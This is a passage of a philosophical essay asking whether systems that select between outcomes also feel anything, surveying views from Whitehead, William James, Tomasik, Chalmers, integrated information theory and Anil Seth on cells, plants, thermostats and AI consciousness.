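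The biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson attributed such worlds to all living things, including those without nerves. They start from the idea that a living cell is autopoietic, or self-producing: its chemical reactions make the parts, including the membrane, that allow the reactions to continue. Because the cell can fail at this, some things around it help it continue and others threaten it. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism, such as a bacterium, whose metabolism can use it. When an organism deals with its surroundings in terms of what they mean for its own continuation, Varela and Thompson call this "sense-making".

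Self-production alone doesn't quite provide this, because it is all or nothing. A cell either keeps producing itself or falls apart, and self-production alone gives it no better or worse condition to respond to in the meantime. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore argued that sense-making also requires the ability to detect a drift towards breakdown and counteract it in time. *E. coli* seems to do something like this when it swims away from a poison before it dies. With that addition, sense-making is a good account of what it is to have a point of view. But it covers only what organisms do and what keeps them alive, so by Nagel's reasoning it leaves open whether they feel anything.

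### Subjective but not conscious

The philosopher Jakub Jonkisz separates subjectivity from consciousness. In his account, a state is subjective if only the organism that has it can access it, from its first-person perspective. He explains how such privacy could have evolved. Each species can detect only certain kinds of light, sound and chemicals, broadly the ones its ancestors found useful. An individual's development and gene regulation narrow the range further, and its present condition and location determine what it can detect at a given moment. Even clones, or identical twins who grow up together, end up different. Jonkisz calls this process biological individuation.

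He also suggests that subjectivity mainly serves selection. A changing environment offers far more information than any organism could use, and an organism that responded to all of it would be slower to find what it needed. Individuation works as a filter, built up over evolution and then over a single life.

On Jonkisz's account, every state that carries information within an organism is subjective, because the organism's history has individuated it. Experiments on unconscious processing in people appear to show that some of these states are not conscious, so a state can be subjective without being conscious. If Jonkisz is right, a defender of the argument from selection could show that every decision in nature is subjective without showing anything about how widespread consciousness is.

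The argument is weak at its first step, because individuation shows that an organism's informational states are unique to it, not that it has first-person access to them. No two old cars start in quite the same way on a cold morning, because each has its own history of wear, but nobody concludes that each car has private access to the state of its engine. Unless Jonkisz means only uniqueness by "subjective", which makes the word very weak again, he needs a further reason to think that there is someone to whom the states are accessible.

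Jonkisz's account of consciousness is also more compatible with the original argument than it may seem. He proposes that subjective contents become conscious when the organism uses them in action, probably by degrees. A bacterium uses the state of its receptors to control its swimming. If that counts as action in the relevant sense, the bacterium is slightly conscious, so Jonkisz needs a stricter notion of action to separate subjectivity from consciousness.

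### Whitehead's decisions

In *Process and Reality* (1929), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead applies the word "decision" to everything that happens. He describes the world as made up of events, which he calls actual entities or actual occasions, rather than lasting things. He uses "decision" in its root sense of "cutting off". Each event becomes one definite thing by taking on some possible forms and excluding the rest. He states that this doesn't imply conscious judgment, although consciousness plays a part in some decisions. The Castle Rock in Edinburgh, he writes, exists from century to century because of the decisions made in the earlier events of its history.

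Whitehead also describes every event as an act of experience. An event "feels" what earlier events supply and combines this into a unity. "Feeling" is his name for the basic operation that makes something outside an event part of it. Yet he thinks that consciousness is uncommon and that "consciousness presupposes experience, and not experience consciousness". He treats consciousness as a special element in some feelings, so an event may be conscious of part of its experience or of none of it.

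This sounds like Jonkisz's separation, but whether it is depends on what Whitehead means by experience. If his events have felt experience in Nagel's sense, he is a panpsychist, and what he considers rare is something closer to awareness. If "feeling" only means that one event takes account of another, he is claiming only that the past affects everything that happens, which adds little to the example of the falling stone. The stronger reading fits the text better, because Whitehead compares his use of "feeling" with Descartes's remark that it at least seems to him that he sees light and feels heat, and he attributes an emotional tone even to the exclusion of something from an event.

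It is therefore coherent to hold that subjectivity is universal but consciousness is not, though Whitehead and Jonkisz would mean different things by this. Jonkisz could allow that many living things have a subjective side without feeling anything, while Whitehead allows that an event feels something without being aware of anything. Neither position supports inferring feeling from selection. Jonkisz denies that inference for some states, and Whitehead doesn't derive experience from decision, because he has already defined his events as acts of experience.

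### The tree, its buds and its cells

Whitehead attributes decisions to the events that make up the Castle Rock, and doesn't need to suppose that the rock as a whole has a perspective. With living things, it is harder to say which system a selection belongs to. A tree sheds its leaves in autumn, which saves it water and protects it from frost but kills the cells in the leaves. If having needs gives a system a point of view, the leaf cell and the tree both have one, and shedding the leaves is bad from the cell's point of view but good from the tree's.

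Uexküll's theory has this difficulty built into it. In the *Foray*, he draws on the nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes Müller to contrast machines with living tissue. Cold, heat and acid affect a machine as they would any lump of metal, but a living muscle responds to all of them by contracting. The optic nerve likewise produces a sensation of light whether light, pressure or an electric current stimulates it. Uexküll concludes that each living cell is a machinist who perceives and acts. But then a tick contains a vast number of subjects besides the tick itself, and he needs to explain how their worlds relate to the tick's.

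Whitehead thinks the relation differs from one kind of body to another. He holds that all the life in a body is the life of its individual cells, so each animal has millions of centres of life. He thinks we need to explain why control is ever unified, rather than why a personality sometimes splits. Worms and jellyfish seem to him little more than harmonised cells, because when one is cut in two, the halves go on functioning independently. Insects have some central control. Even a human heart can go on beating outside the body, but the human brain coordinates its inheritance from the rest of the body so richly that there is a "presiding" occasion at each moment. In the simplest bodies, the occasions are closer to a democracy, and he sees no reason to suppose that single cells or vegetation have a "living person" at all.

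This is a plausible picture of control, and experiments can test parts of it. To find out whether a selection belongs to a whole plant or to its parts, researchers can interrupt the connections between the parts and see whether the outcome changes. If a pea's two roots would have grown just as much on two separate plants, the plant's "choice" between pots is only two local responses. When thale cress is wounded, however, the calcium signal travels to other organs and makes them do something they would not have done by themselves, so it is reasonable to say that the whole plant responds.

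The results might well differ from one selection to the next, with a bud responsible for one and the whole tree for another. This causes no trouble for points of view in the weak sense. A town, a district within it and a family within the district can all have interests, and we don't need to decide which of them really has them. Felt experience seems different, because if a cell and the tree both feel something, it makes sense to ask how their feelings are related.

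### Twelve men and a sentence

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), argued that feelings in the parts can never add up to a feeling in the whole. He was arguing against evolutionary philosophers who held that every atom has a tiny consciousness, and that this "mind-dust" combines into larger minds as atoms combine into bodies. The same objection applies to the view that a tree's experience is made of its cells' experiences.

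James imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, there is no consciousness of the whole sentence. The same would be true of a hundred feelings. However tightly they were packed, each would remain the feeling it was, without awareness of the others. A feeling that belonged to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling and an entirely new fact. The original hundred might regularly precede it, but nobody could deduce it from them.

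James supports this with an analogy from algebra. The philosophers he is criticising treat an idea of *a* plus an idea of *b* as if they were one idea of *a* and *b* together. He says this is like confusing *a*² + *b*² with (*a* + *b*)². If *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, the first is 25 and the second is 49. The difference is 2*ab*, a term that involves both quantities. The separate ideas similarly lack a single knower who has both.

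These examples rest on James's general claim that things combine only by having a joint effect on something else. Muscle fibres pull together because they are attached to the same tendon. A statue is one thing to a person who looks at it, but in itself it is a collection of marble particles. James says that even water is just hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new arrangement, and that its new properties, which seem to make it a counterexample, are the effects of that arrangement on our senses and on other substances. On this view, a botanist who speaks of the tree's choice may be adding up the responses of many cells, and the sum may exist only for the botanist.

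The philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that the feeling of a tone consists of many tiny feelings, because people hear taps as separate noises up to about sixteen a second and as a continuous tone when they come faster. James answered that the taps could merge in the nerves before anyone feels anything. Similarly, separate electric shocks make a frog's muscle twitch, while rapid ones hold it in a steady contraction that need not consist of unnoticed twitches. James also argued that if a large system feels something, it doesn't follow that each of its parts feels a little, just as a pound weight may tip a balance that an ounce doesn't move at all.

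James's own solution was that a conscious state is a single new fact that corresponds to a whole brain process and has no smaller feelings as ingredients. This avoids the problem of combination, but it counts against a smooth series from cells to people. If the tree or the person has a feeling that isn't made of the cells' feelings, then something new appears at that level. James admitted that his conclusion left no unbroken path from lower minds to higher ones.

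A different reply is that the twelve men are a poor model of a brain, because they stand in silence while nerve cells constantly affect one another. Perhaps the right kind of interaction makes a single mind, and James left it out of his example. One of his own observations supports this. He remarks that if specks of feeling could fuse on their own, cutting the connections between two parts of the brain ought to make no difference, since a knife doesn't touch feelings. In fact, such cuts do separate what a person hears or sees from the rest of his thinking. But if the twelve men passed their words along the row, the last man might learn the whole sentence. That still wouldn't show that the row had a thought. Anyone who thinks a richer pattern of interaction would make a difference has to say which pattern and why.

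The philosopher Luke Roelofs takes the much bolder view that every sum of concrete things is a distinct conscious subject, according to Schwitzgebel and Nelson's *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn’t Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* (2025). On this view, the cell, the bud and the tree all have the experience, as does the sum of one leaf and the Castle Rock, so there is no point in asking which of them has it. Roelofs softens this by distinguishing conscious subjects in general from intelligent ones, which are much rarer. But if any collection is a subject, being a subject doesn't depend on selecting, maintaining a boundary or having needs, so the view doesn't rely on the argument from decision-making.

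Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system forms an irreducible whole, has a rule that prevents subjects from overlapping. Without such a rule, one could also reject James's assumption that each feeling belongs to only one mind. Two subjects could perhaps share a single experience, so a cell's feeling might belong both to the cell and to something larger.

### How many subjects?

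Schwitzgebel and Nelson think the difficulty comes partly from assuming that the number of subjects must be a whole number. They define a conscious subject as a bundle of experiences that belong together. A man who tastes a cake, feels the warmth of his tea and remembers his childhood has these experiences jointly, and there is something it is like to do so. If each experience is unified with each of the others, and with nothing else, there is exactly one subject. A subject in this sense is narrower than a person or a body, so one body could in principle contain several.

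Schwitzgebel and Nelson's main argument adapts a thought experiment from Roelofs in which two conscious brains are joined one nerve connection at a time until there is only one subject. There are four possibilities. The number of subjects could stay the same throughout, there could have been no subjects at the start, the number could change at a single connection, or it could change gradually. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside the first two, which appeal only to people who think that everything is conscious or that nothing is. A sudden change seems implausible to them because one connection makes so little physical difference. That leaves gradual change, with a stretch in the middle where the number is neither determinately one nor determinately two.

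They give a similar argument for the range between no subjects and one. The number there could be indeterminate, meaning that there is no fact as to whether it is zero or one, or it could be intermediate but definite, such as 0.36. They find that other philosophers resist fractions more than indeterminacy, and they don't insist on fractions. For larger numbers, a single figure may be useless. If a conscious machine consists of an orbiting computer and 200 robots, connected just closely enough to make it unclear whether the machine is one subject or 201, it would be misleading to average the two and say 101.

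Real organisms give the idea some support, at least in their structure. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention sponges, lichens and birch forests whose trees are joined at the root. An octopus's arms work partly independently of its head, so the octopus might be one subject or nine. The Hogan twins, two girls whose brains overlap, can each report some of what the other senses, but they have different personalities.

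The number of subjects could become unclear if their experiences overlap. Two creatures that have a million experiences each, and share only the faint sound of a distant motor, are plausibly two subjects. If they instead share a million experiences, and differ only in that one side experiences a green dot and the other a red dot, they look more like a single subject who is very slightly disunified. If the creatures' brains gradually fuse, the first case turns into the second, and somewhere in between it is no longer clear how many subjects there are.

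For this to happen, unity must be able to fail in an unfamiliar way. The green dot is unified with the shared experiences, and those with the red dot, but the green dot is not unified with the red one. Many philosophers reject this because they can't imagine what it would be like. Schwitzgebel and Nelson answer that the demand to imagine it contradicts itself, because imagining the whole arrangement in a single act would unify the very experiences that are supposed to be separate. People's failure to imagine it therefore doesn't show whether such a creature could exist. This is a good reply to the argument from imagination, though it doesn't by itself show that partial unity is possible.

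Panpsychists face a harder objection. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that three claims cannot all be true: nothing at the fundamental level of reality is vague, the unity of experience is fundamental, and the unity of experience can be vague. Someone who thinks experience arises from complicated brain processes can easily reject the second claim, but this is harder for someone who counts experience and its unity among the basic ingredients of the world. They may have to accept definite but intermediate degrees of unity, or follow Roelofs and count every collection as a subject. The people most inclined to attribute experience to cells and trees may therefore find it hardest to say that there is no fact about how many subjects a tree contains.

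The argument also assumes that there are experiences to count, since it starts with two conscious brains or ends with one. If nothing in a birch forest feels anything, the forest has exactly zero conscious subjects, even though it may have no definite number of trees and its cells, stems and root systems may each make their own selections.

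## Whether the argument covers all computation

Cells and trees at least have needs. A simple program has none, but Tomasik's version of the argument covers it too. Here is one that controls a heater:

```
1  if the temperature is below 19 °C, switch the heater on
2  if the temperature is above 21 °C, switch the heater off
3  wait one minute, then go back to line 1
```

Suppose a thermostat program runs on a cheap chip in a hallway. At 18 degrees, the chip switches the heater on. At 20 degrees, the conditions for switching it on or off aren't met, so the chip leaves the heater on if the hall has been warming up and off if it has been cooling down. The same reading can therefore leave the heater on or off, depending on a setting the chip already holds, so the chip makes decisions in the thin sense, like any other thermostat. If every decision involves some feeling, the chip's decisions do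 too.

### From brains to everything else

Tomasik asks you to imagine telling a stranger everything your brain is doing, down to the firing of each cell, without using words such as "feeling" or "vision". The stranger would probably conclude, wrongly, that you were describing an unconscious machine. Tomasik infers that our usual way of judging physical systems fails in the one case where we know the answer, so we shouldn't rely on it to conclude that an insect feels nothing.

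This is a good reason not to be too confident that simple things lack feeling, but it is no reason to think they have it. The man would say the same about a detailed description of a rock, and in that case he might be right.

Tomasik's positive argument starts from the brain. Every thought and feeling has some trace in brain activity, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that consciousness just is that activity, as it appears from the inside. The activity is computation, because it takes in information, works on it and produces behaviour. He finds no break between the computations in brains and all the others. Some signals in the brain reach many other systems and some stay local, but this is a matter of degree. Neurons are only one way to transmit information. Turing-completeness, the ability to run any algorithm given enough time and memory, might be a sharper boundary, but he sees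 no reason why feeling should depend on such a technical property. He concludes that every computation has its own form of consciousness, usually one too alien for us to imagine.

He doesn't think that simple systems have thoughts like ours. He once carried some flies outside in a plastic bag and wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, a protein that moves particles across a membrane. He decided it wasn't, because the pump has nothing that corresponds to seeing the flies or making an effort. He also doesn't think that behaviour alone shows how conscious a system is. A machine that answered every question by looking up a stored reply might talk like a person, but its computation would be shallower, and so would its consciousness.

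The argument is weakest where it moves from the brain's computations to computation in general. Digestion is a chemical process, and no sharp break separates its chemistry from other chemistry, but a rusting nail doesn't digest even slightly. Tomasik answers that consciousness seems too fundamental to depend on one kind of architecture. That is an intuition, and people who think consciousness is more like digestion don't share it.

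### The broad definition and the chair

Tomasik can count every physical process as computation because he defines computation broadly, as any lawlike change from input conditions to output conditions. In the narrow sense, a system computes when it carries out an algorithm and its causal organisation matches the algorithm's steps. The chip in the hallway computes in both senses, but a puddle drying in the sun computes only in the broad one, unless we count trivial algorithms.

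Much of the appeal of tying consciousness to computation comes from the narrow sense. It seems plausible that a brain's processing matters rather than its material, so another material would do equally well if it did the same processing. Tomasik relies on this idea when he argues that particular implementations can't matter. But the broad sense doesn't separate the processing from the material. Two different chips running the thermostat program carry out two different physical processes, and we need the narrow sense to say what those processes have in common. In the broad sense, "consciousness is computation" means only that consciousness is some kind of physical process, which most materialists already believe, including those who think that only animals are conscious.

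Tomasik also gives a shorter argument, in which he describes a concept as a cluster in a space of possible things. Everything in the space is a finite distance from the cluster's centre, so everything has "nonzero similarity to any concept", including the concept of consciousness.

Being similar to something isn't the same as being a lesser case of it. By the same reasoning, everything would be slightly a chair, since a tree stump is quite similar to a chair, a boulder is less similar, and even a cloud is barely similar. The reasoning would also make you slightly unconscious as you read this, because you have some similarity to unconscious objects.

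Tomasik would probably accept the chair example. He says much the same about life, finding traces of it in rocks because they move when pushed and "reproduce" when they split. He makes a possible exception for concepts that match a strict division in nature, such as the one between matter and antimatter. Anyone who thinks felt experience is a fundamental property of the world can use this exception to reject his remark. For everyone else the remark is true, but only because of how he measures similarity.

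Tomasik discusses a related objection from Augustine Lee, who points out that a car can drive but its steering wheel has no "drive"-ness of its own. Tomasik calls this a valid point, but replies that how much mind we find in simple physics depends on how broadly we define "mind", and that our moral sentiments should settle the definition. On this proposal, a process is conscious to the degree that we feel moral concern for it.

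That doesn't address Nagel's question, which was whether there is something it is like to be a given system. If that question has an answer for the chip, the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about chips. Tomasik is open about this and calls his view a "poetic panpsychism". But his conclusion is then a proposal about how to use a word and whom to care about, and it leaves open whether the hallway contains any feeling.

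### Chalmers's thermostat

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), takes seriously the idea that a thermostat might have experiences, but for different reasons. He thinks that facts about experience don't follow from physical facts, so further laws must connect the two. He suggests that one such law might concern information, meaning physical differences that affect what happens next. Perhaps each information state has a corresponding experience. The obvious objection is that a car engine and a compact-disc player also contain information in this sense. Chalmers could restrict the law to certain kinds of information, but he first asks whether it would be so bad to accept experience everywhere.

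His thermostat has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. It would therefore have three different experiences with no further structure. We might picture these as a visual field that is all black, all white or all grey, though he warns that even this is far richer than the thermostat's experiences would be.

To make the idea less strange, he moves down a scale from people through dogs, mice, lizards, fish and slugs to simple neural networks and finally the thermostat. A mouse can tell many things apart by sight, and its experience plausibly differs wherever it can perceive a difference. Further down the scale, experience might stop abruptly, but he thinks this unlikely. It might also fade faster than perception does, but then some animals would perceive a great deal and experience very little. He finds it at least as natural to suppose that experience becomes simpler as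 perception does, and that something like a thermostat has the simplest experience.

People may object that a thermostat has no room for consciousness, or that we already understand everything it does. Chalmers replies that a brain is no different, because even if we understood every process in it, we wouldn't find consciousness among them or need it to explain the brain's behaviour.

In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, a response to Lloyd's use of small neural networks as models of consciousness, he asks what else experience might require. He thinks it doesn't require the ability to report experiences, since dogs and cats probably have them without being able to report them. Nor does it require the ability to think about one's own states, because we seem to experience the edges of our visual field without thinking about them. Complexity matters only if it makes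 some further function possible, and he can't identify what that function would be. The essential part of colour vision seems to be making distinctions and using them to control behaviour, which very simple systems also do. He adds that none of this explains why such processes should involve any experience.

The argument assumes that experience accompanies every distinction a system makes. Blindsight is an apparent counterexample, because patients can tell apart lines that they report not experiencing. Chalmers suggests that information we process unconsciously may be part of the experience of some other subject within the brain. This suggestion reconciles blindsight with the assumption, but it also means that blindsight, the best-studied case, can no longer be evidence for or against it.

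He doesn't claim to have shown that thermostats have experiences, and he says he is much less confident of panpsychism than of his general view that experience needs laws of its own. He also considers whether information has to be amplified until it makes a large difference, or whether only certain kinds of causation count. He suspects there may be some such restriction and that thermostats might satisfy it anyway. He shows that a conscious thermostat isn't absurd, but the argument from selection requires a considerably stronger conclusion.

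### Whether a rock runs every program

So far we have assumed that the chip runs the thermostat program regardless of how anyone interprets it. John Searle denied that anything runs a program independently of interpretation. He said that, on the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor. Hilary Putnam tried to prove something similar in 1988. If they are right, either a rock has every kind of mind that a program could produce, or running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

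Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), goes through Putnam's proof using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, so we can label its conditions in the first minute *s*₁, those in the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. To have the rock run a program that alternates between two states, A and B, we define A as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program requires. We could match the rock to any other sequence by grouping the conditions differently.

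Chalmers replies that the rock matches only a record of one run. To run a program, a system must also be able to go through the right steps in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that has no label. The thermostat chip would switch the heater off if the hall reached 22 degrees, even if the hall never gets that warm. A videotape of Chalmers's life might go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it couldn't respond differently if something else happened.

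This doesn't quite defeat Putnam's argument, and Chalmers himself shows how to repair it. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it would meet the stricter condition for every program that takes no input. Programs with input require more, but a device that records all its inputs can still meet the condition if it has the right outward behaviour. For example, one machine might always print zero, while another checks whether a number is prime and then prints zero regardless. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine would count as running the second machine's program.

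Chalmers therefore requires a program's state to have several components, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions to affect one another as the program specifies. A fake would still be possible in theory, but each region would have to keep a record of all the others at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, making them about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that a perfect definition would exclude even these fakes.

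His answer is convincing against the rock and the wall. But it still allows one object to run several programs, and he accepts that a computer running two sufficiently complex programs might have two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, thinks that cases in which one system implements several automata at once undermine the idea that the right computation is sufficient for a mind.

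It is also unclear whether unrealised possibilities can matter to experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on the claim that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on a particular run. This would revive the problem if experience depended only on what actually happens. Chalmers mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin that makes this seem plausible. Suppose someone blocks a connection in your brain that isn't currently in use. This changes what your brain would do in other circumstances, and so which program it implements, but it is hard to believe that it changes what you are feeling now. Chalmers says only that the argument needs separate treatment.

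Tomasik can avoid the dispute because his view doesn't require rocks to run word processors. For him, a rock has whatever consciousness goes with being a rock. But he can't use Chalmers's answer as support, since Chalmers holds that running a complex program is a demanding condition, which rocks don't meet. Every system does implement some trivial program with a single state, but anyone who concludes from this that everything feels would have to show that even a trivial program is enough for feeling.

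### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, in which consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch start from five features they attribute to every experience: existence, composition, information, integration and exclusion. They derive from each a requirement that a physical system must meet to be conscious. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), one could in principle apply these requirements to any system to find out whether it is conscious, how conscious it is and what its experience is like.

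The theory's main quantity is Φ (phi). It roughly measures how much we can learn about a system's past and future from the present state of the whole, beyond what we can learn from its parts separately. To find it, we imagine dividing the system in two by cutting the influence of one part on the other, and work out how much information is lost. We do this for every possible cut and use the one that loses the least. If some cut loses no information, Φ is zero, because the system was never a single whole.

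Suppose two switches each copy the other's position once a second. Cutting the influence in either direction makes a difference, so Φ is above zero. Now suppose there are three switches in a row, and the second copies the first while the third copies the second. The later switches don't influence the earlier ones, so cutting influence in that direction changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any purely feed-forward system, in which signals travel only from input towards output, however large and capable it is.

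*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that a feed-forward system has zero Φ even if it is functionally equivalent to a system with loops and a high Φ. Both systems would report being conscious, but the theory implies that only one of them would be right. No test of behaviour could confirm the difference, and this is a problem because scientists usually rely on what people say to find out what they experience.

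The program a computer runs doesn't determine its Φ either, because a new program changes what is in the memory but leaves the circuits connected as before. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compare a small system of logical units with a basic computer that simulates it perfectly. They find that, by the theory's standards, the two differ in experience whatever system the computer simulates. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that an ordinary computer would probably break up into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, but that a silicon brain wired like a natural one would be conscious.

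A brain contains many overlapping systems, such as the whole cortex, the cortex without one cell, and each half of the cortex. Under the theory, only the overlapping system with the highest Φ is conscious. The argument is that an experience has certain contents and no others, so the system that has it must also have definite borders. If each half of a brain had a Φ of 6 and the whole had a Φ of 10, only the whole would feel anything. Tomasik, by contrast, thinks that a person, the parts of her brain and the society around her can all be conscious at once in their own ways.

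The exclusion rule would settle whether a cell or the tree containing it has the experience, but the argument for the rule is weak, because two overlapping systems could each have a definite experience. The rule also implies that if connections between people ever gave a group a higher Φ than its members, the members would stop being conscious.

Tononi and Koch partly agree with the argument from selection about simple systems. They think that consciousness comes in degrees and that even some very simple systems may have a little of it. But they deny that heaps of sand, groups of individuals or feed-forward networks have any. In their theory, consciousness depends on whether a system's causes loop back on themselves, and a system can select between outcomes without such loops.

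### Seth's case for life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism. The cellular theory of Reber and colleagues also excludes machines, but it includes every cell.

Seth first questions whether computation could be enough for consciousness. Engineers design computers so that a program gives the same result on any suitable machine, whereas evolution had no reason to keep a brain's processing separate from its material. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao, nitric oxide carries signals in the brain and passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. In another, some neurons fire partly to prevent damaging chemicals from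 building up, so their signals also serve as maintenance.

These details matter to a well-known argument for conscious machines. If surgeons replaced your neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, you would behave as before. It would be odd if your experience faded without affecting your behavior, so it seems that silicon can support experience. Seth replies that perhaps no chip could do exactly the same job. This weakens the argument but, as he acknowledges, doesn't show that silicon can't support experience. A machine might also be conscious without being a copy of a brain.

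He also points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that simulates a storm, so a simulated brain needn't feel anything. A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation is enough to carry it out. The storm comparison therefore can't settle whether a simulated brain would feel anything until we know whether experience is a computation, like addition, or something else, like rain.

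Seth's positive case starts with the theory that brains perceive by predicting their sensory signals and correcting the errors. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body, and they serve mainly to regulate it so that it survives. Seth thinks that emotions and moods, which feel good or bad, come from this regulation. The regulation extends down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. He suggests that beneath all other experience there may be a shapeless feeling of being alive.

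This plausibly explains why human experience is so closely concerned with the body. It is less clear why something with no body to maintain couldn't have another kind of experience. The thermostat program also regulates, since it keeps the hall between two temperatures, but it plays no part in producing the hardware that runs it. Seth therefore needs a reason to think that self-production matters to feeling in general and not only to ours.

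Some published replies question this point. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them. Schwitzgebel similarly objects in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it isn't always clear which property computers lack or why it matters. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks that relying so heavily on prediction is probably "a wrong turn".

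Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, goes further. It points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and to unexpected abilities in very minimal systems, and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious. That may be true, but limits could exist even if we can't find them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google hold that "life is inherently computational", a view that *Only what is alive can be conscious* contrasts with Seth's. If they are right, showing that consciousness depends on life wouldn't show that it depends on something other than computation. They don't claim that AI can be conscious.

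Seth thinks consciousness is unlikely in AI as it is currently developing, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. He believes people overestimate chatbots because they associate language with minds. When the biologist Richard Dawkins's encounter with the chatbot Claude drew public attention, Seth responded with *Richard Dawkins’ chatbot isn’t conscious*, which describes the chatbot as "just all talk".

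Someone who thinks the right computation is sufficient for consciousness can disagree with Seth about AI and still deny that thermostats feel anything. On the global workspace theory, for example, a system needs mechanisms that select information and make it widely available. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* reports that it seems possible to build these mechanisms into conventional AI systems. Our three lines of code don't have them.

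### Verdicts on the hallway

| Position | Does the thermostat program involve feeling? | Reason | Current AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | Yes, very slightly | Every physical process is a computation, and every computation has some form of consciousness | Conscious, perhaps in ways very unlike us |
| Chalmers in 1996 | Possibly | It makes distinctions and acts on them, and nothing further is obviously necessary | Could be conscious if they have the right causal organisation |
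| Putnam and Searle | The program gives no reason to think so | Under some interpretation, a rock or a wall runs it too | Running a program is not enough |
| Global workspace theory, as a theory of computation | No | It doesn't select information and make it available to many processes | Could be conscious if they have a workspace |
| Integrated information theory | The program doesn't settle it | Φ depends on how the chip's circuits affect one another | Not conscious as a whole on ordinary computers, whatever they run |
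| Seth | No | The chip isn't alive and doesn't maintain itself | Unlikely to be conscious |

Suppose the chip breaks and a caretaker does its job by hand. Once a minute he reads the thermometer, follows the three lines and works the switch. He is conscious, but does the whole arrangement of man, thermometer and switch also have a much simpler experience of its own? Tomasik would say yes. Chalmers could allow it, since he thinks a person who carries out a sufficiently complex program by hand might bring about a second mind. Integrated information theory would rule it out if the caretaker's brain has a higher Φ than any larger system that includes it. Seth would presumably also say no, because the caretaker is alive but the arrangement is not.

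## Whether a system that selects also feels

Seth's view allows for living things that feel nothing, but the psychologist Arthur Reber, the botanist František Baluška and William Miller have developed a theory that rules them out, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness. It holds that all living organisms, and nothing else, are conscious and aware of themselves, and that they find what they sense pleasant or unpleasant.

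In 2016, Reber attributed sentience to creatures with flexible cell walls, sensitivity to their surroundings and the ability to move about, according to Woodruff (2016) in *Bacteria and the cellular basis of consciousness*. An oak has rigid cell walls and cannot move about, so it would not qualify. The version of the theory that Reber and colleagues published in December 2023 includes plants and instead requires a membrane around the cell, machinery throughout the cell for receiving and assessing information, and a memory that the cell can draw on. They say that only living cells meet these requirements, but a robot with a casing, a few sensors and a memory chip seems to meet them too, unless "assessing" already means something that only living things do.

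In *Cell consciousness*, Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024) also complain that the theory now claims more about what cells experience. It began with the most basic kind of feeling, but its proponents now write that each cell in a body must "know that it knows" and also know that other cells know. Robinson and colleagues point out that experiments have found evidence of knowing that others know only in people, apes, monkeys, dolphins and crows. The basic claim that a cell feels something doesn't depend on these later claims.

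### What bacteria can do

Reber and colleagues first support their theory by arguing that bacteria learn by association, form stable memories, find routes, make decisions and anticipate events. In colonies, some cells put themselves at risk to help others in distress. They find it inconceivable that "dumb" genetic mechanisms produce all this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such abilities "competence without comprehension", meaning that an organism can do something well without understanding it. Reber and colleagues reply that evolution would then have had to produce each competence separately, and that it is simpler to suppose that the first cells were sentient.

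Supposing that a bacterium feels doesn't make it much simpler to explain. It would still need one receptor for sugar and another for oxygen, genes for each, and some way beyond feeling to build a flagellum.

Some of the items on the list are also doubtful. Robinson and colleagues know of no convincing evidence that bacteria learn by association. Bacteria do prepare for events, but natural selection can explain this. When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, for example, the cell first gets warmer and then runs short of oxygen. If a mutation makes warmth trigger the response to low oxygen, the cell's descendants are ready sooner. The lineage thus acquires a useful connection without any individual bacterium learning it.

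Defenders of cell consciousness have cited the ability of some cells to get through mazes as a sign of foresight. Mallatt and colleagues describe an experiment on social amoebae and human cancer cells that found a simpler cause. The cells break down the attractant that reaches them. They soon use it up in a dead end, while more keeps arriving along the passage that leads to its source. This creates a gradient ahead of the cells that they can follow around corners.

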